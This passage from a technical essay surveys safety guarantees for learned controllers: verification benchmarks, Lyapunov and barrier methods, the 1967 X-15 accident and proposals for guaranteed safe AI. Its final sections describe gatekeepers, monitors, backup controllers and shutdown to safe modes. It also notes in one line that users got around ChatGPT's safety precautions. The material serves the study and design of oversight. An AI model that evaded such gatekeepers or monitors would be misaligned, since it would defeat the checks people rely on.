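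Sublinear regret alone does not ensure safety, even though it now compares whole paths. An agent that earns full reward for 9,900 steps and then blocks the vat for good has a regret of 100 after 10,000 steps, because the production lost after step 10,000 does not count. An algorithm that blocked the vat √T steps before the end of every run would have sublinear regret and a 100% chance of disaster. The algorithm in the 2025 paper avoids this weakness because it also satisfies a bound on total extra risk that tends to zero as T grows.

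The assumptions are substantial. The agent must observe the full state, know the class that contains the mentor's policy, and be able to measure how far a state is from earlier ones. Local generalization must also hold for how actions change the state. It may not hold with any useful constant L if the state is a plain temperature reading. For example, the mentor can safely warm an egg by one degree at 68.8 °C, but the same action at 69.1 °C sets the egg. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a medical risk jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that a better encoding would place spots just below and just above that size far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding, but it needs an exact measure of distance under it. They compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

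According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can approach optimal reward even with a suboptimal mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one. That result requires a finite number of states and a finite number of hypotheses about the environment. The 2025 theorem removes both restrictions, but its bounds weaken quickly as the number of dimensions grows. With ten dimensions, the bounds on average regret and on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrink in proportion to T^(−1/22), which reaches 0.1 only at T = 10²². Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

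## Computed and experimental tests of learned controllers

Engineers usually use reinforcement learning without theorems of this kind. They train a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, until its actions earn enough reward. After training, the weights are fixed and the network is an ordinary function from states to actions. Engineers can then analyse the closed-loop system that contains it, as they would with a controller designed by hand.

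### Failure within seven steps

Bacci and Parker bounded the probability that such a network fails within k steps. Their controllers balance a pole that either pivots on a fixed point or stands on a moving cart. A controller fails when the pole tips too far for it to recover. Each network has three layers of 64 neurons. Each action has a 20% chance of happening twice.

The calculation is easy from a single starting state. Seven steps allow at most 2⁷ = 128 patterns of single and double actions, and a program can add up the probabilities of those that end in failure. For a whole region of starting states, Bacci and Parker's program uses the boxes described earlier and must determine which action the network chooses within each box. For each action, it calculates lower and upper bounds on a number that is negative wherever the network chooses that action. Bounds of −3 and −1 mean that the network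 chooses the action throughout the box, and bounds of 1 and 4 mean that it doesn't choose it anywhere in the box. Bounds of −2 and 3 don't show whether either is true, so the program halves the box and tries again.

For the pivoting pole, seven steps produced about 160,000 boxes, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and took roughly 50 minutes. The pole on the cart produced up to 75,000 boxes and took about 30 minutes. In part of the starting region the bound was zero, so from there no pattern of faults can tip the pole within seven steps. Elsewhere, a high bound may result from boxes that are too large rather than from a bad controller.

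Seven steps is a short horizon for controllers trained in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A pole may already be moving too fast to save but not reach the critical angle by step seven. An engineer also cannot just reapply the bound every seven steps, because by then the pole may be in a state with a worse bound or outside the starting region.

### Horizons of up to forty seconds

Each year, developers of reachability software test their tools on a shared set of neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 tasks on the same hardware. Each tool computes a set containing every state the system can reach from any starting state in a region, without random faults. It can prove a requirement, disprove it or return "unknown".

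| Task | Requirement | Tools that proved it, with running times |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows | immrax 0.1 s, JuliaReach 0.5 s, CROWN-Reach 2.9 s, CORA 3.2 s |
| Cart with a rotating arm | Stay within set limits for 20 s | CROWN-Reach 2.9 s, CORA 9 s, JuliaReach 66 s |
| Double pendulum | Stay within set limits for 1 s | CROWN-Reach 67 s, JuliaReach 14 min |
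| Quadrotor | Reach a band of altitudes and stay there, over 5 s | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 58 min |
| Robot with standard training | Avoid an obstacle for 6 s and end at the goal | CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | none |

Some controllers failed. Three tools found a run in which a simulated aeroplane leaves its permitted limits, and JuliaReach located the violation within 0.7 seconds. When CORA finds such a run by simulation, it also encloses the run in reachable sets, because numerical errors could make the simulation misleading.

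Whether a tool returns "unknown" depends heavily on the starting region. In the docking task, the simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach could prove the requirement after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. For the quadrotor, they had to shrink the range of each of six starting variables a hundredfold, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

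Whether a network meets a requirement also depends on how the model connects it to the machine. In one task, a pendulum must stay within a certain range of angles from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Three tools proved that it does, assuming that the network updates its action every 0.05 seconds. But immrax models the same network as responding continuously, and in that model the pendulum reaches the range too late from one corner of the starting region.

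A similar difference appears in a task where a network advises a human pilot every second for ten seconds, while the aircraft descends at 22.5 feet per second toward another about 130 feet below. The aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically if the pilot always chooses the middle one of the accelerations that fit the advice, but not if the pilot always chooses the worst one. These guarantees therefore depend on the pilot's behaviour as well as the network's.

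One requirement, similar to convergence, is that a pole on a cart must be almost exactly upright, and the cart almost exactly centred, from second 8 to second 10. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof has to follow 500 decisions. Only CORA succeeded, in 227 seconds, after its developers cut each starting range to 40% of its original width, which left 2.6% of the original volume of starting states. The proof shows that the pole settles on time from these states, but does not rule out a fall after second 10.

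Training a controller on whole sets of states instead of single points can make it easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues include a second controller for the robot task, which its designers trained this way. All four tools verified it, and CORA took 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 for the first controller. Still, no network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, and the tools solved essentially the same tasks as in 2025.

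### Learned Lyapunov functions

To prove convergence, an engineer can train a second network V to serve as a Lyapunov function and then check it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, gives the criterion for a system that moves from x to g(x) at each step. Let S be an invariant set that contains the equilibrium x\*, and let V be zero at x\* and positive elsewhere in S. If some κ > 0 satisfies

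V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κ·V(x) for every x in S,

then every trajectory from S converges to x\*. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ · V(x(0)), so the check also establishes a rate. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. A rate of this kind can supply the stopping time that the truncation lemma needs.

Verifiers usually check a box of states, but trajectories may leave the box. For the vat with c = 8, the function V = x₁² + 27·x₂² decreases along trajectories everywhere away from equilibrium. If an engineer has checked this only for |x₁| ≤ 5 and |x₂| ≤ 1, the check proves convergence only from the region V < 25, which fills 76% of the box. From (4.5, 1), for example, the hot element drives the egg's temperature out of the box in about a minute. The fraction is much smaller in higher dimensions, where an ellipsoid that touches every face of a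 box fills 8% of it in six dimensions and 0.03% in twelve.

Many networks consist of neurons that output either zero or a linear function of their inputs, whichever is larger. Such a network divides the state space into regions, and V is linear in each. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses these regions to check the Lyapunov conditions. It verified a network of 80 neurons in 1,519 seconds (about 25 minutes), while α,β-CROWN, the verifier in the tutorial, had no result for that network after two hours. A later paper on the same tool, *Hyperlyve* (2026), reports checks that took seconds where α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, Vibecheck, reached a one-hour limit. The tool's developers made both comparisons. If a candidate fails, the tool finds a counterexample in every region that violates the conditions, and the designer can use these counterexamples to retrain the candidate.

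The number of regions rises steeply with the dimension of the system. One layer of 80 such neurons can divide a plane into at most 3,241 regions, a four-dimensional space into about 1.7 million, and the quadrotor's twelve-dimensional space into about 70 trillion. A fast check of a small system is therefore weak evidence that the method will work for a quadrotor.

The later paper's comparison also excludes a small box around the equilibrium from the problem. Conditions that hold only outside this box can show that a trajectory gets close to the equilibrium, but proving convergence requires a separate argument for the states inside. If the behaviour near the equilibrium is linear, that argument can be based on the eigenvalues.

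Verifiers can prove all-time guarantees too. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to look for invariant sets of AI-controlled systems. The verifier takes a function and a box of inputs, and tests whether every output lies in a given set. If the function advances the closed-loop system by one step and maps every state in a box S into S, then S is invariant. This one-step check avoids the accumulated error that made CORA fail in the docking task. However, a system can be stable even when a box around its equilibrium is not invariant, as with the vat. α,β-CROWN may also return "unknown", for instance when it runs out of time.

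### When the equations are unknown

All these checks need equations for the physical process. If nobody has them, an engineer can train a network to predict how the machine moves. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, prove invariance for such a learned model. Their program checks sampled states and uses a margin to cover the states in between. Let every relevant state lie within δ of a sample, let k₁ and k₂ be Lipschitz constants of the safety function and the model, and let each step last Δt. If every sample has an action that satisfies the safety condition with a margin of

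ε = k₁ · (1 + k₂·Δt) · δ,

then every state in between has an action that satisfies the condition itself.

The samples have to be dense. A regular grid that puts every point of a box with sides of length 1 within 0.01 of a sample needs about 5,000 points in two dimensions and more than three trillion in six. The conclusion also applies only to the learned model, and the real machine may move differently.

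Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, measure the error in a model's predicted rate of change with conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranks. They record N trajectories of the real system up to time T and note the largest error along each. They sort these N errors from smallest to largest and, for a permitted failure probability p, let q be the one at position (1 − p)(N + 1), rounded up. With 19 trajectories and p = 5%, q is the largest of the 19 errors.

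The method assumes that the errors, including the one on the next trajectory, are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it exceeds all 19 others with probability at most 1/20. The model's error therefore stays within q until time T with probability at least 95%.

The controller then allows for an error of size q. With a barrier function h that is non-negative in the safe set, it chooses an action for which the model predicts

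dh/dt ≥ −k·h + ‖∇h‖·q,

where ‖∇h‖ is the steepness of h. If the error is at most q, the real system satisfies dh/dt ≥ −k·h and stays safe until T. A similar margin in the Lyapunov condition gives V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0)) · exp(−bt) until T. Hsu and Tsukamoto call this finite-horizon exponential stability. Despite its name, it is a finite-horizon guarantee and leaves the trajectory after T open.

They tested the method on four simulated systems:

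| System | Requirement | Horizon | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Approach upright at a set rate | 5 s | 90% |
| Cruise control | Stay at least one second behind the car ahead | 5 s | 95% |
| Car at constant speed | Steer around an obstacle | 10 s | 90% |
| Pole on a cart | Approach upright at a set rate | 5 s | 95% |

In all four tests, the controllers that allowed for the model's error met the requirement, while those that treated the model as exact did not. Hsu and Tsukamoto simulated 30 runs per controller for the pendulum and for cruise control. The stated confidence comes from the theorem and its assumption. Thirty successes alone would be weak evidence, since a controller that fails on average once in 20 runs has a 21% chance of passing all 30.

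High confidence requires many trajectories, because the number recorded, N, must be at least (1 − p)/p, where p is the allowed failure probability. Nine are enough for 90% confidence and 19 for 95%, but a failure probability of one in a million requires 999,999. The confidence is an average over possible sets of recordings, so a particular set can give lower coverage. With 19 trajectories and a target of 95%, there is about a 14% chance that the true coverage is below 90%, because 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14.

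Even if the assumption holds every time, an engineer who renews a 95% guarantee every five seconds can guarantee only a 40% chance of a safe minute, because twelve risks of 5% can add up to 60%. The assumption may well fail, for instance if the engineer recorded the trajectories on a dry road and the car now drives on ice. Hsu and Tsukamoto describe a weighted version of the guarantee that tolerates such changes but subtracts a term from the confidence to account for them.

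For the steered car, h is itself a trained network and may violate its condition in places. If the violation is at most v, the bound on h becomes

h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0)) · exp(−kt) − (v/k) · (1 − exp(−kt)).

With h(x(0)) = 1, k = 2 per second and v = 0.1, the right-hand side becomes negative after 1.5 seconds, so the bound no longer guarantees safety for five seconds. Estimating v from a second set of trajectories lowers the confidence further. If each estimate fails with probability at most 10%, the combined bound holds with probability at least 80%.

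### Violations during training

Some networks in the competition learned by imitating an existing controller, while the docking network learned by trial and error. A verifier needs only the final weights, so its verdict does not depend on how many collisions training caused.

Bacci and Parker trained each controller for 6,000 episodes. Over the first 1,200, they reduced the share of random exploratory actions to 1%, so after that a full 1,000-step episode still contained about ten random actions on average. If the pole tipped too far, the episode ended and the next could begin with the pole restored, so training could continue after a fall from which the controller could not have recovered. Their bounds apply to the trained network, which no longer explores.

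A simple calculation shows how different the risks during and after training can be. Suppose that the chance of a violation in episode n is 1/(n + 1), independently of earlier episodes. Over 6,000 episodes, the expected number of violations is 8.3. If training then stops and the chance stays at its next value, it is 1/6,002 per episode, and a test of 100 episodes has only about a 1.7% chance of revealing a violation. But the chance of completing all the training without one is

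(1/2) · (2/3) · (3/4) ⋯ (6,000/6,001) = 1/6,001.

If a violation destroyed the machine, only about one machine in 6,000 would survive training, and that machine would probably pass the test. As training continues, the chance of a violation per episode tends to zero, but the expected total number of violations grows without limit.

Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, argue that most real-world applications need safety during training as well, such as when a drone learns in an unknown environment or people are nearby. A shield such as that of Feng and colleagues can provide this safety because it checks each action before the machine carries it out, however poor the current policy is. But such filters may find no action that satisfies the safety condition, or may leave the agent stuck, two failures described earlier that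 Kushwaha and Biron count among the unsolved problems. Training in a simulator removes the physical danger, but a controller that is safe there may fail on the real machine if the simulator is inaccurate.

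## Accident investigations

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 research aircraft broke up less than five minutes after launch, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. The aircraft had a controller that adjusted its own settings in flight. Nobody had proved that this controller was stable, so the accident is not an example of a proved limiting guarantee failing. But investigators have timed the events to the second, and engineers have since claimed that a controller with a stability proof would have saved the aircraft.

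The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at 45,000 feet. *The X-15 Airplane* (Dana, 1992) describes a typical flight in which the engine burned for about 85 seconds and the aircraft coasted to 250,000 feet, where the air is too thin for its tail surfaces to work. It then glided to a landing about 11 minutes after release. Of the three aircraft built, only the third, the X-15-3, had the self-adjusting MH-96 controller.

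### How the controller set its gain

The MH-96 compared the aircraft's rate of turn with the rate the pilot had commanded, and moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the difference, by a factor called the gain. In thick air, a small movement of the tail turns the aircraft sharply, so a gain that is too high makes it oscillate, while in thin air the same gain has almost no effect. An X-15 passed between thick and thin air within minutes.

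NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 coped without measuring the air. It raised the gain until the control system was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate slightly, then kept the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, express the rule as

y = |filtered control signal| − k,

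where the filter passes only frequencies at which instability might appear and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative.

*Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by Thompson and Welsh, describes two ways this rule could go wrong. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's movements contain some of the frequencies that pass the filter, so they could lower the gain even when the system was stable. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so that the gain rose past the critical value. The oscillation then grew until the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, and continued as a limit cycle, a repeating motion that sustains itself.

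The surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees a second, so swinging from 10 degrees on one side to 10 degrees on the other took at least 0.77 seconds, but the designers wanted the aircraft to respond in pitch with a time constant of half a second. A correction that arrives so late may push the aircraft in the direction it is already moving. Stability for small disturbances did not imply stability for large ones. In NASA's simulator, the aircraft followed a small roll command closely, but a large one drove the surfaces to their speed limit, and the aircraft strayed from the command and slipped sideways.

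The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a pitch oscillation could leave no tail movement available to control roll. NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason. In one of them, the problem began with a modest pitch command from the pilot.

Despite these problems, NASA considered the MH-96 better than the fixed-gain controllers of the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. It also called the system's reliability excellent. The system had only two persistent failures in 65 flights, the last of which was the fatal flight, and an estimated mean time between failures of 200 hours. For a 12-minute flight, that mean implies a failure risk of about 0.1%. But these figures cover only component failures, and the limit cycle could occur with every component of the controller working.

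### The last flight

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives clock times for the main events. The table converts them to minutes and seconds after launch.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | At about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for a computer and his instruments |
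| 1:27 | He switches his attitude display to a special precision mode |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, banks further than planned, and the nose begins to drift right |
| 2:21 | He reports the loss of automatic damping in pitch and roll |
| 2:44 | The ground announces a peak altitude of about 261,000 feet |
| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
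| 3:18 | The ground tells him that he is a little high but in good shape |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The spin ends after three turns, with the aircraft diving upside down at 45 degrees |
| 4:30 | The controller enters a limit cycle and drives the surfaces at full speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Thompson and Welsh found from the flight data that the disturbance repeatedly pushed the gains below their critical values. The drops in gain also affected the small rockets, because the MH-96 switched them on based on the gain. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance and was very likely unable to recognize the problem.

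Adams's display made the problem harder to see. One instrument showed different information in its normal and precision modes, and his movements of the rocket control were consistent with reading it as if it were in normal mode. He did not correct the drift. On the ground, the incoming data had been erratic since the arcing began, and one member of the team reported a control problem during the wing-rocking. The flight controller nevertheless kept telling Adams that his heading was good. By the time the aircraft met thicker air, it was flying partly sideways. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) places the start of uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound).

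Adams came out of the spin, but seven seconds later the limit cycle began. The air thickened quickly as the aircraft dived, so the same movements produced ever larger forces. The aircraft broke up about 65,000 feet above sea level under accelerations of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways. Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the loads from this oscillation. They also find that Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took direct control of the rockets, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

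The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the limit cycle began and less than four minutes after the first electrical fault. A statement about its eventual behaviour after a disturbance could not have ruled out harm on this timescale. A limiting analysis that included the surfaces' speed limit could still have revealed the danger before anyone flew the aircraft, because a limit cycle is itself a motion that a system settles into.

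### A redesigned controller

Dydek and colleagues asked whether the X-15 would have survived with a modern adaptive controller. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96, and modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface after 80 seconds. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, and near its peak altitude it left the planned path and spun into a dive.

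They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller designed from stability theory. Near a steady flight condition, their model of the aircraft is

dx/dt = A·x + B·Λ·sat(u) + d.

The vector x contains the deviations of the angle of attack, the sideslip angle and the three rates of rotation. The controller commands the surface angles u, which the function sat limits to ±30 degrees. The constant d represents an imbalance. The matrix Λ gives the fraction of its effectiveness that each control retains, which is 1 for a healthy control and 0.2 for the damaged tail surface. Even the maximum command of 30 degrees therefore has the effect of only 6 degrees at the damaged surface.

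The controller operates without the value of Λ. It compares x with the response of a stable reference model and adjusts its settings according to the error e between them. If a surface is already at its limit, part of this error comes from saturation, and adapting to that part would only increase the commands to a surface that cannot respond further. The controller therefore calculates the saturation error s and adapts only to e − s.

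For this design, Dydek and colleagues claim guaranteed stability and an upper bound on the adjustable settings. The guarantee requires that each surface still works in its normal direction, even if weakly. Because it relies on equations linearized around the commanded trajectory, it covers only starts close enough to that trajectory. They cite other work for the proof and do not state how close the start must be, or how large the yaw angle and the loads can become along the way. Even when e − s is small, e can be large if the surfaces stay saturated for long.

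In the simulation, the aircraft started in balanced flight at the first of ten conditions along the planned path. With the same 80% loss, the new controller completed the manoeuvre almost as well as it had without the fault, although the control surfaces were at or near their limits for significant periods. This is good evidence that the new design tolerates one severe fault that the reconstructed MH-96 does not. The simulation provides no evidence that the new controller could recover from a spin or an inverted dive, because the aircraft did not start in either.

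Dydek and colleagues make the much stronger claim that with today's controllers all 200 flights would have been safe, "without a single exception". Dana's account contradicts this, because it describes two engine failures that a better adaptive controller would not have prevented. On one early flight an engine exploded as it started, and on another the engine failed. Both flights ended in damaging emergency landings. In the second landing, the flaps also failed to extend, the landing gear collapsed, and the aircraft rolled over, crushing three of the pilot's vertebrae.

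The claim about the fatal flight is also weaker than it looks. An 80% loss in one control surface is enough to reproduce much of the accident, but that does not show that such a loss occurred. The simulated aircraft did not rock its wings too far or recover from its spin, and Dydek and colleagues think their model probably becomes inaccurate soon after the start of the dive in which the real aircraft broke up.

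Their actuator model also limits the angle of each surface but not its speed. The same researchers later revised the design in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), and that controller likewise accommodates saturation in magnitude. In the real aircraft's last 17 seconds, the surfaces were moving at their maximum speed, so a theorem that assumes they can move faster does not cover this part of the accident.

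Dydek's thesis on the same aircraft, *Guaranteed margins and performance for an adaptive flight control system*, develops numerical methods for analysing an adaptive controller while its settings are still changing. Once the settings have converged, the closed-loop system is linear, and engineers have standard ways to calculate how much error it tolerates. Those methods do not apply before then, although Dydek considers the earlier phase arguably more crucial for an aircraft.

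### Proofs that left out part of the system

In the 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues simulated adaptive controllers that had convergence proofs. When they added small, fast dynamics that the proofs had omitted, the controllers became unstable.

A small example shows how this can happen, and how it differs from harm during a transient. Let a process obey dx/dt = x + u, so that without control x grows exponentially. The controller applies u = −k·x, and its gain k starts at 0 and grows at the rate dk/dt = x². To prove convergence, take

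V = x²/2 + (k − 2)²/2.

Then

dV/dt = x·(x − k·x) + (k − 2)·x² = −x².

V can fall by only a finite amount, so the total of x² over time is finite, and x therefore converges to zero from every starting point.

This theorem is correct, but it allows a large excursion while the gain is still too low. Dividing the equation for x by the equation for k and integrating gives

x² = x(0)² + 2k − k²,

which is largest at k = 1. From x(0) = 0.01, x rises to just over 1, a hundredfold increase, before it returns to zero. If x = 0.5 causes permanent damage, the damage occurs even though the model is exact and the theorem true. The guarantee fails to prevent harm because it has the wrong horizon.

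Now suppose that the model is wrong. The controller's command passes through two successive lags of 0.1 time units each before it reaches the process. The characteristic equation for a fixed gain becomes

(s − 1)·(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0,

and all its roots have negative real parts only if k lies between 1 and 16.2. In the original model, every gain above 1 was safe.

Without noise, the gain k would stop near 2. But if sensor noise keeps the average of the measured x² at 0.01 or more, k climbs from 2 to 16.2 within about 1,420 time units. The system then begins to oscillate with growing amplitude, and the controller can't stop it because it can only raise k. Rohrs and colleagues found that persistent disturbances could drive up the gain in this way until it excited dynamics missing from the model.

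Here the harm comes after a long period of apparently good behaviour. Replacing the convergence theorem with a proof of safety for 10,000 time units would not help if the proof used the same model, because that model omits the two lags.

### Rival accounts of one flight

NASA published a new review of the X-15 accident, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). The reviewers, who included Barshi and Orr, wanted to determine how the aircraft's systems had failed and how people and automatic systems had interacted.

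Dydek and colleagues say that no recorded flight data were available, and they base their reconstruction on the radio transcript. The reviewers instead use reconstructed flight data. In 1970, Thompson and Welsh had already plotted the aircraft's attitude and pitch gain from the flight.

In the simulation, the heading drifts because one tail surface has weakened, and the main question is whether the controller can compensate. In the reviewers' account of the accident, noise makes several systems unreliable at once, the pilot and the ground fail to recognize it, and the limit cycle destroys the aircraft only after it has spun and recovered. Barshi and colleagues put much of the blame on decisions outside the controller, and think the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if the ground team had aborted the flight. They also fault managers for not requiring tests of the experiment's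 equipment under flight conditions.

The pilot's role remains disputed. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original investigation considered vertigo a contributing factor and the only explanation for Adams's failure to notice the drift. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the experiments, and instead point to the display and his extreme workload.

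More precise timing would not resolve all of these disagreements. The record shows when the aircraft broke up, but not when the breakup became inevitable. That happened when the aircraft left the viability kernel introduced earlier, and finding that moment requires knowing what every other choice of controls would have done. Adams's recovery from the spin shows that a spin was not always fatal. Yet NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* credits the recovery to "some combination" of his technique and the aircraft's natural stability, so it remains unclear what another pilot or a controller could have achieved from the same state. Any answer has to come from a model and is limited by what that model omits.

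The record is not enough to establish which guarantee would have prevented the accident. A proof that loads would stay within the structural limits for the whole 12-minute flight would have covered the relevant harm and period. But if the proof had assumed working sensors and clean electrical power, its assumptions would have failed one minute after launch.

A single accident also gives little information about how often accidents happen. One loss in 65 flights is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk per flight between about 0.04% and 8%. The accident does not show how many stable controllers make dangerous excursions, because the MH-96 was not provably stable and investigators rarely write reports on flights that end safely.

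Another X-15 flight shows how much the outcome can depend on the type of fault. In June 1967, five months before the accident, the first X-15 lost all electrical power at Mach 4 and 100,000 feet. Its pilot, Pete Knight, restarted one of the two units that drove the hydraulics, but not its generator. He coasted over the peak of his trajectory, re-entered the atmosphere and landed on a dry lake without electricity. The X-15-3 never lost power completely, but the noise corrupted the signals its controller used and made its pilot's instruments unreliable.

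## Guarantees proposed for AI systems

Engineers could write down equations for the X-15, and they knew roughly what loads would break it. For an AI system that manages a power grid or gives medical advice, nobody has such a complete model of the surroundings, and people may disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, nevertheless argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to supply quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach has three components:

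- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces evidence that others can audit.

For the vat, the world model would be the equations for the egg and the element, with limits on the disturbances. The specification might be "the egg sets during a shift with probability at most 0.1%", and the verifier could compute reachable sets or search for a barrier function. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to household robots, medical diagnosis and the screening of DNA orders. They consider testing insufficient because it covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

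The world model doesn't have to predict everything exactly. For people, it can give a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for every one of them. The aircraft analysis worked the same way, allowing for the possibility that the pilot might choose the worst acceleration that fits the advice.

### What converges in an asymptotic guarantee

Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the assurance can be a proof, a probability bound, an asymptotic guarantee or something comparable. "Asymptotic" can refer to two different quantities here, only one of which describes how the controlled system behaves over time.

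The verifier's estimate of the risk may converge as the verifier does more computation. Suppose a fixed controller has a 0.9% chance of setting the egg during an eight-hour shift. The verifier might estimate 0.2% after a minute of computing and 0.7% after an hour, and approach 0.9% if it ran forever. Each estimate is of the risk over the same eight-hour shift, which is a finite horizon. Nothing happens to any egg while the verifier computes, so a factory can wait for a better estimate before it switches the vat on.

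For Dalrymple and colleagues, a guarantee can also be a proof that the AI system's own behaviour will converge toward satisfying the specification as the system receives more data or computation. If the data come from running the real vat, this is a limiting guarantee, and the system may ruin the vat while still learning.

Even when an estimate can converge without causing harm, it is of little use without an error bound. Suppose the verifier simulates shifts at random and counts failures. The share of failures converges to the true risk in the model, but convergence alone doesn't bound the error after 1,000 simulations. That requires a separate calculation. If none of the 1,000 shifts fails, solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 for the risk p gives an upper limit of about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

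Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar distinction in grading verifiers from 0 to 10. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input only if they ran for ever. At level 8, a formula also gives the amount still uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, so their definition includes some guarantees that they do not consider strong.

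A sound bound still applies only to the model, so Dalrymple and colleagues correct for the chance that the model is wrong. If a policy provably satisfies a specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the policy should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and ε equal to one in a million, this lower bound is 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and 7% for a month.

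They therefore suggest that developers deploy a system for a limited period and verify it again before the next one. If the new check fails, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. Like the controllers whose every plan ends in a safe state, this scheme requires that the safe mode still be within reach when the period ends. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot simply switch off its controller on the road. Repeating the proof helps only if someone has rechecked the model, since the same proof about the same wrong model will succeed every time.

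### ARIA's programme and its change of course

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is trying to build tools for such guarantees. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million, according to the programme's web page.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan. AI systems would help people to write world models and specifications, and would search for proofs. A "gatekeeper" would admit an autonomous system to a power grid, say, only after a simple, trusted program had checked a proof that

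for every C in I, P(the trajectory from C is unsafe) ≤ p,

where I is the set of plausible starting conditions. Many of the proofs would link two times. If condition A holds at time t₀, then condition B holds at time t₁ with a probability in a stated range. Such a statement covers the time in between only if B rules out earlier harm, as "the egg is liquid at t₁" does.

One design in the plan checks each action just before the system takes it. The verifier must certify that a backup controller would very likely still be able to bring the system to safety afterwards. If the certification fails or takes too long, the backup controller takes over at once. If each certificate were certain, induction would give safety for all time, as it does for the car that can always finish its old plan. Because each certificate is only very likely to be right, the bound on the total risk grows with the number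 of actions. If each may be wrong with probability 0.01%, the bound reaches 10% after 1,000 actions.

ARIA had reserved £18 million for one institution to train AI systems for this workflow, but cancelled the plan while it was still selecting teams. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon appear without ARIA's money.

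The money instead funded software tools that AI agents can use to produce and check formal proofs. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann also considers a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and a separate team will attack that software.

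The new focus favours a different kind of guarantee, one that holds for all time. For example, an invariance argument can prove that a firewall never forwards an unauthorized message. A program's code also models the program far more exactly than any equations model a power grid. The match is not perfect, since Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Ammann still plans for physical applications later, including systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller have a joint certificate.

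### Can anyone enclose the real world in a model?

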